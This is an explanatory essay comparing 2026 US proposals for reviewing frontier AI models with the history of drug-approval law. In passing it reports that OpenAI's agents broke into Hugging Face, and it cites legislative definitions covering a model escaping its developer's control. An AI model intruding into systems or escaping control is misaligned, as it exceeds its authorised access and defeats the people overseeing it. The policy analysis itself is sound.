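Trump signed the order on June 2, and the Federal Register printed it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it is about defending government computers, and only its third section deals with the release of models. That section gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

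A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The 30-day limit applies to the time before that release, which may come earlier than the public release, although people often describe it as a 30-day review before public release. A developer could also offer less time, such as a week.

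The benchmark only determines which models the government may examine. The order sets no standard that a model must meet and no penalty for releasing one that does badly. It also leaves out dangers unrelated to computer security, so a model that could help a novice grow a virus would be covered only if it was also good at hacking.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

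### A license in disguise

Within weeks, the White House used one of those other powers, export controls. When Anthropic moved to widen access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, the government barred foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said the ban was so hard to enforce that it had to shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with new restrictions. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to.

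The Cato Institute called this "a licensing system in disguise". It complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but argued that an agency created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons, decide on technical grounds and allow appeals. The FDA had treated Upjohn this way over Panalba, explaining in a written order what was wrong with the company's studies.

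The complaint about missing standards is convincing, since the order contains none. Cato also reports that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and lifted them after private talks, but some of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the dispute. Cato has less support for its claim that companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse the voluntary tests. Anthropic says it had worked with officials to test the model and that they had assured it the model was safe, so the case does not show the government punishing a company for refusing.

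### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The bill mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

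A developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, including any assessments of catastrophic risk, by the time it releases the model. It would not have to wait for an official to read the report. The bill prohibits "knowingly" inaccurate statements in the report and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The government would therefore have to prove what the company knew. It had a similar difficulty with the diabetes remedy Banbar.

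The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The rule would apply to companies that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The organization would have a legal right to unredacted records. It would report at least every six months on whether the company's safety practices were adequate, but it would not approve individual models.

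Safety practices would be adequate if they ensured that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This could be a lenient test. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage has an expected cost of $10 million, and a company with billions in revenue could easily claim larger benefits. For a disaster that might kill millions, the result would depend on a tiny probability that nobody knows how to measure. The company would also only have to anticipate benefits, whereas drug companies have had to prove the benefits of their drugs since 1962.

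### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It is similar to the emergency suspension in the 1962 drug law. The order could apply to a model that a company was still developing or using only internally, which would matter in a case like the attack on Hugging Face.

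The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. If the company waited until the tenth day and the Secretary took all 30 days, the Secretary would have only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired.

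A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The Secretary also could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the Secretary did nothing, the restriction would end and the company could continue, so the default would favor the company, as it did under the 1938 drug law.

The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods. A Secretary who published no methods would have less to prove in writing, which is a poor incentive in a field that lacks agreed tests. The company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Until a final order is issued, it could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Violating either order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

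Emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would address much of Cato's complaint. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign rival, might still be able to use export controls.

The bill would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

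In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By November 18 it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

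### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes requirements similar to those of the FRONTIER Act, including published safety plans, reports on new models and regular reviews by outside evaluators. The draft has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

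The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The 1906 drug law also required the government to make its case in court, but by then the drug was already on the market. Anthropic's draft would let officials go to court before a model's release.

Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from sudden restrictions like the one Anthropic faced over Fable. It would also slow the government in an emergency, and judges would have to assess technical evidence without a settled standard for what is dangerous. Anthropic would benefit from the limits it proposes, though that does not make them wrong. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused enough damage or deaths to meet the thresholds. Officials would not have to wait for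 harm on that scale, but they would have to persuade a judge that it was foreseeable and near.

### A ban and a charter

On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would impose much stronger controls, and they later introduced it in both houses. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

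For superintelligence this is a prohibition, because no test result could win approval. Crowell & Moring list several of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured computer systems without authorization. If meeting one of these were enough, the ban might cover models that already exist, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. For less advanced models, the bill would reverse the 1938 rule that let a company proceed if officials failed to act, so a slow agency would prolong the pause.

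Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington proposed the closest match to drug approval. Under the framework she released on October 1, every AI company would need a federal charter, an idea she took from banking. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company". She had not introduced the framework as a bill by November 28, although some news reports had called it one.

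Drug companies run their own trials, and Upjohn withheld bad results about Panalba. Testing AI systems in government facilities would make it harder for a developer to do the same. But the government would need enough experts and computers to test every high-risk system, and a shortage of either would delay releases.

Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, praised the plan. She argued in Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* that AI companies should meet public terms before doing business, as banks, drug makers and nuclear operators do.

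Two other proposals fall between these and the FRONTIER Act. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 7 calls for independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, so this power could not prevent the first such incident.

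The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in the incoming Congress, which may help the stricter proposals, but Trump could still veto them. In September he rejected calls for regulation that he said would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### Comparison with the drug laws

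| Law or proposal | Who must prove what | If officials do nothing | Evidence that counts | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 Act | Government: the drug is adulterated or misbranded | Drug stays on sale | Composition and label | None before sale |
| 1938 Act | Company: the drug is safe | Drug may go on sale after 60 days | "Adequate tests" of safety | Yes, before the deadline |
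| 1962 Act | Company: the drug is safe and effective | Drug stays off the market | Adequate and well-controlled investigations of effectiveness | Yes |
| June 2026 order | Nobody | Model may go on sale | Classified cyber benchmark, used only to select models for review | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Government: the risk is catastrophic and imminent | Model may go on sale | "Adequate evidence" | Yes, by temporary order |
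| Anthropic's draft | Government: the risk is severe and near | Model may go on sale | Whatever persuades the judge | Only through a court |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Left to a new agency, except that superintelligence is banned | Advanced development stays paused | Left to the new agency | Yes |
| Jayapal's framework | Company: a high-risk system is safe | High-risk system stays unreleased | Tests in government facilities | Yes |

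Only Jayapal's framework clearly requires a company to prove that its model is safe, a requirement Hassett's remark implied. None of the proposals requires a company to prove that its model works, as the 1962 law does for drugs. The FRONTIER Act takes a model's benefits into account but does not require evidence of them from controlled studies.

### No definition of a controlled study

The June order contains nothing like the FDA's 1970 rules on controlled studies, and the FRONTIER Act's list of definitions does not include that term. Sanders and Casar would leave the review of models to the new agency they propose. Jayapal's office promises "adversarial stress tests", which can find faults but do not by themselves compare results with and without a model.

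Under the FRONTIER Act, each verification organization would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a license. A new under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for assessments. The under secretary could use these requirements to define a controlled study, as the FDA did by regulation, but would not have to. The FDA took more than seven years after the 1962 law to settle on its definition, and by then investigators had been running randomized drug trials for over two decades.

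Applying the bill's definition of catastrophic risk nevertheless calls for a control group, because the definition counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available". To find out whether a model gives people more help than public sources do, testers need to compare people who use it with people who have only those sources. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices made this comparison.

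That trial was too small to rule out substantial help from AI. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to justify a halt, so such an uncertain result would favor the developer, but Jayapal's framework would require the developer to show that the model was safe, so the result would count against release.
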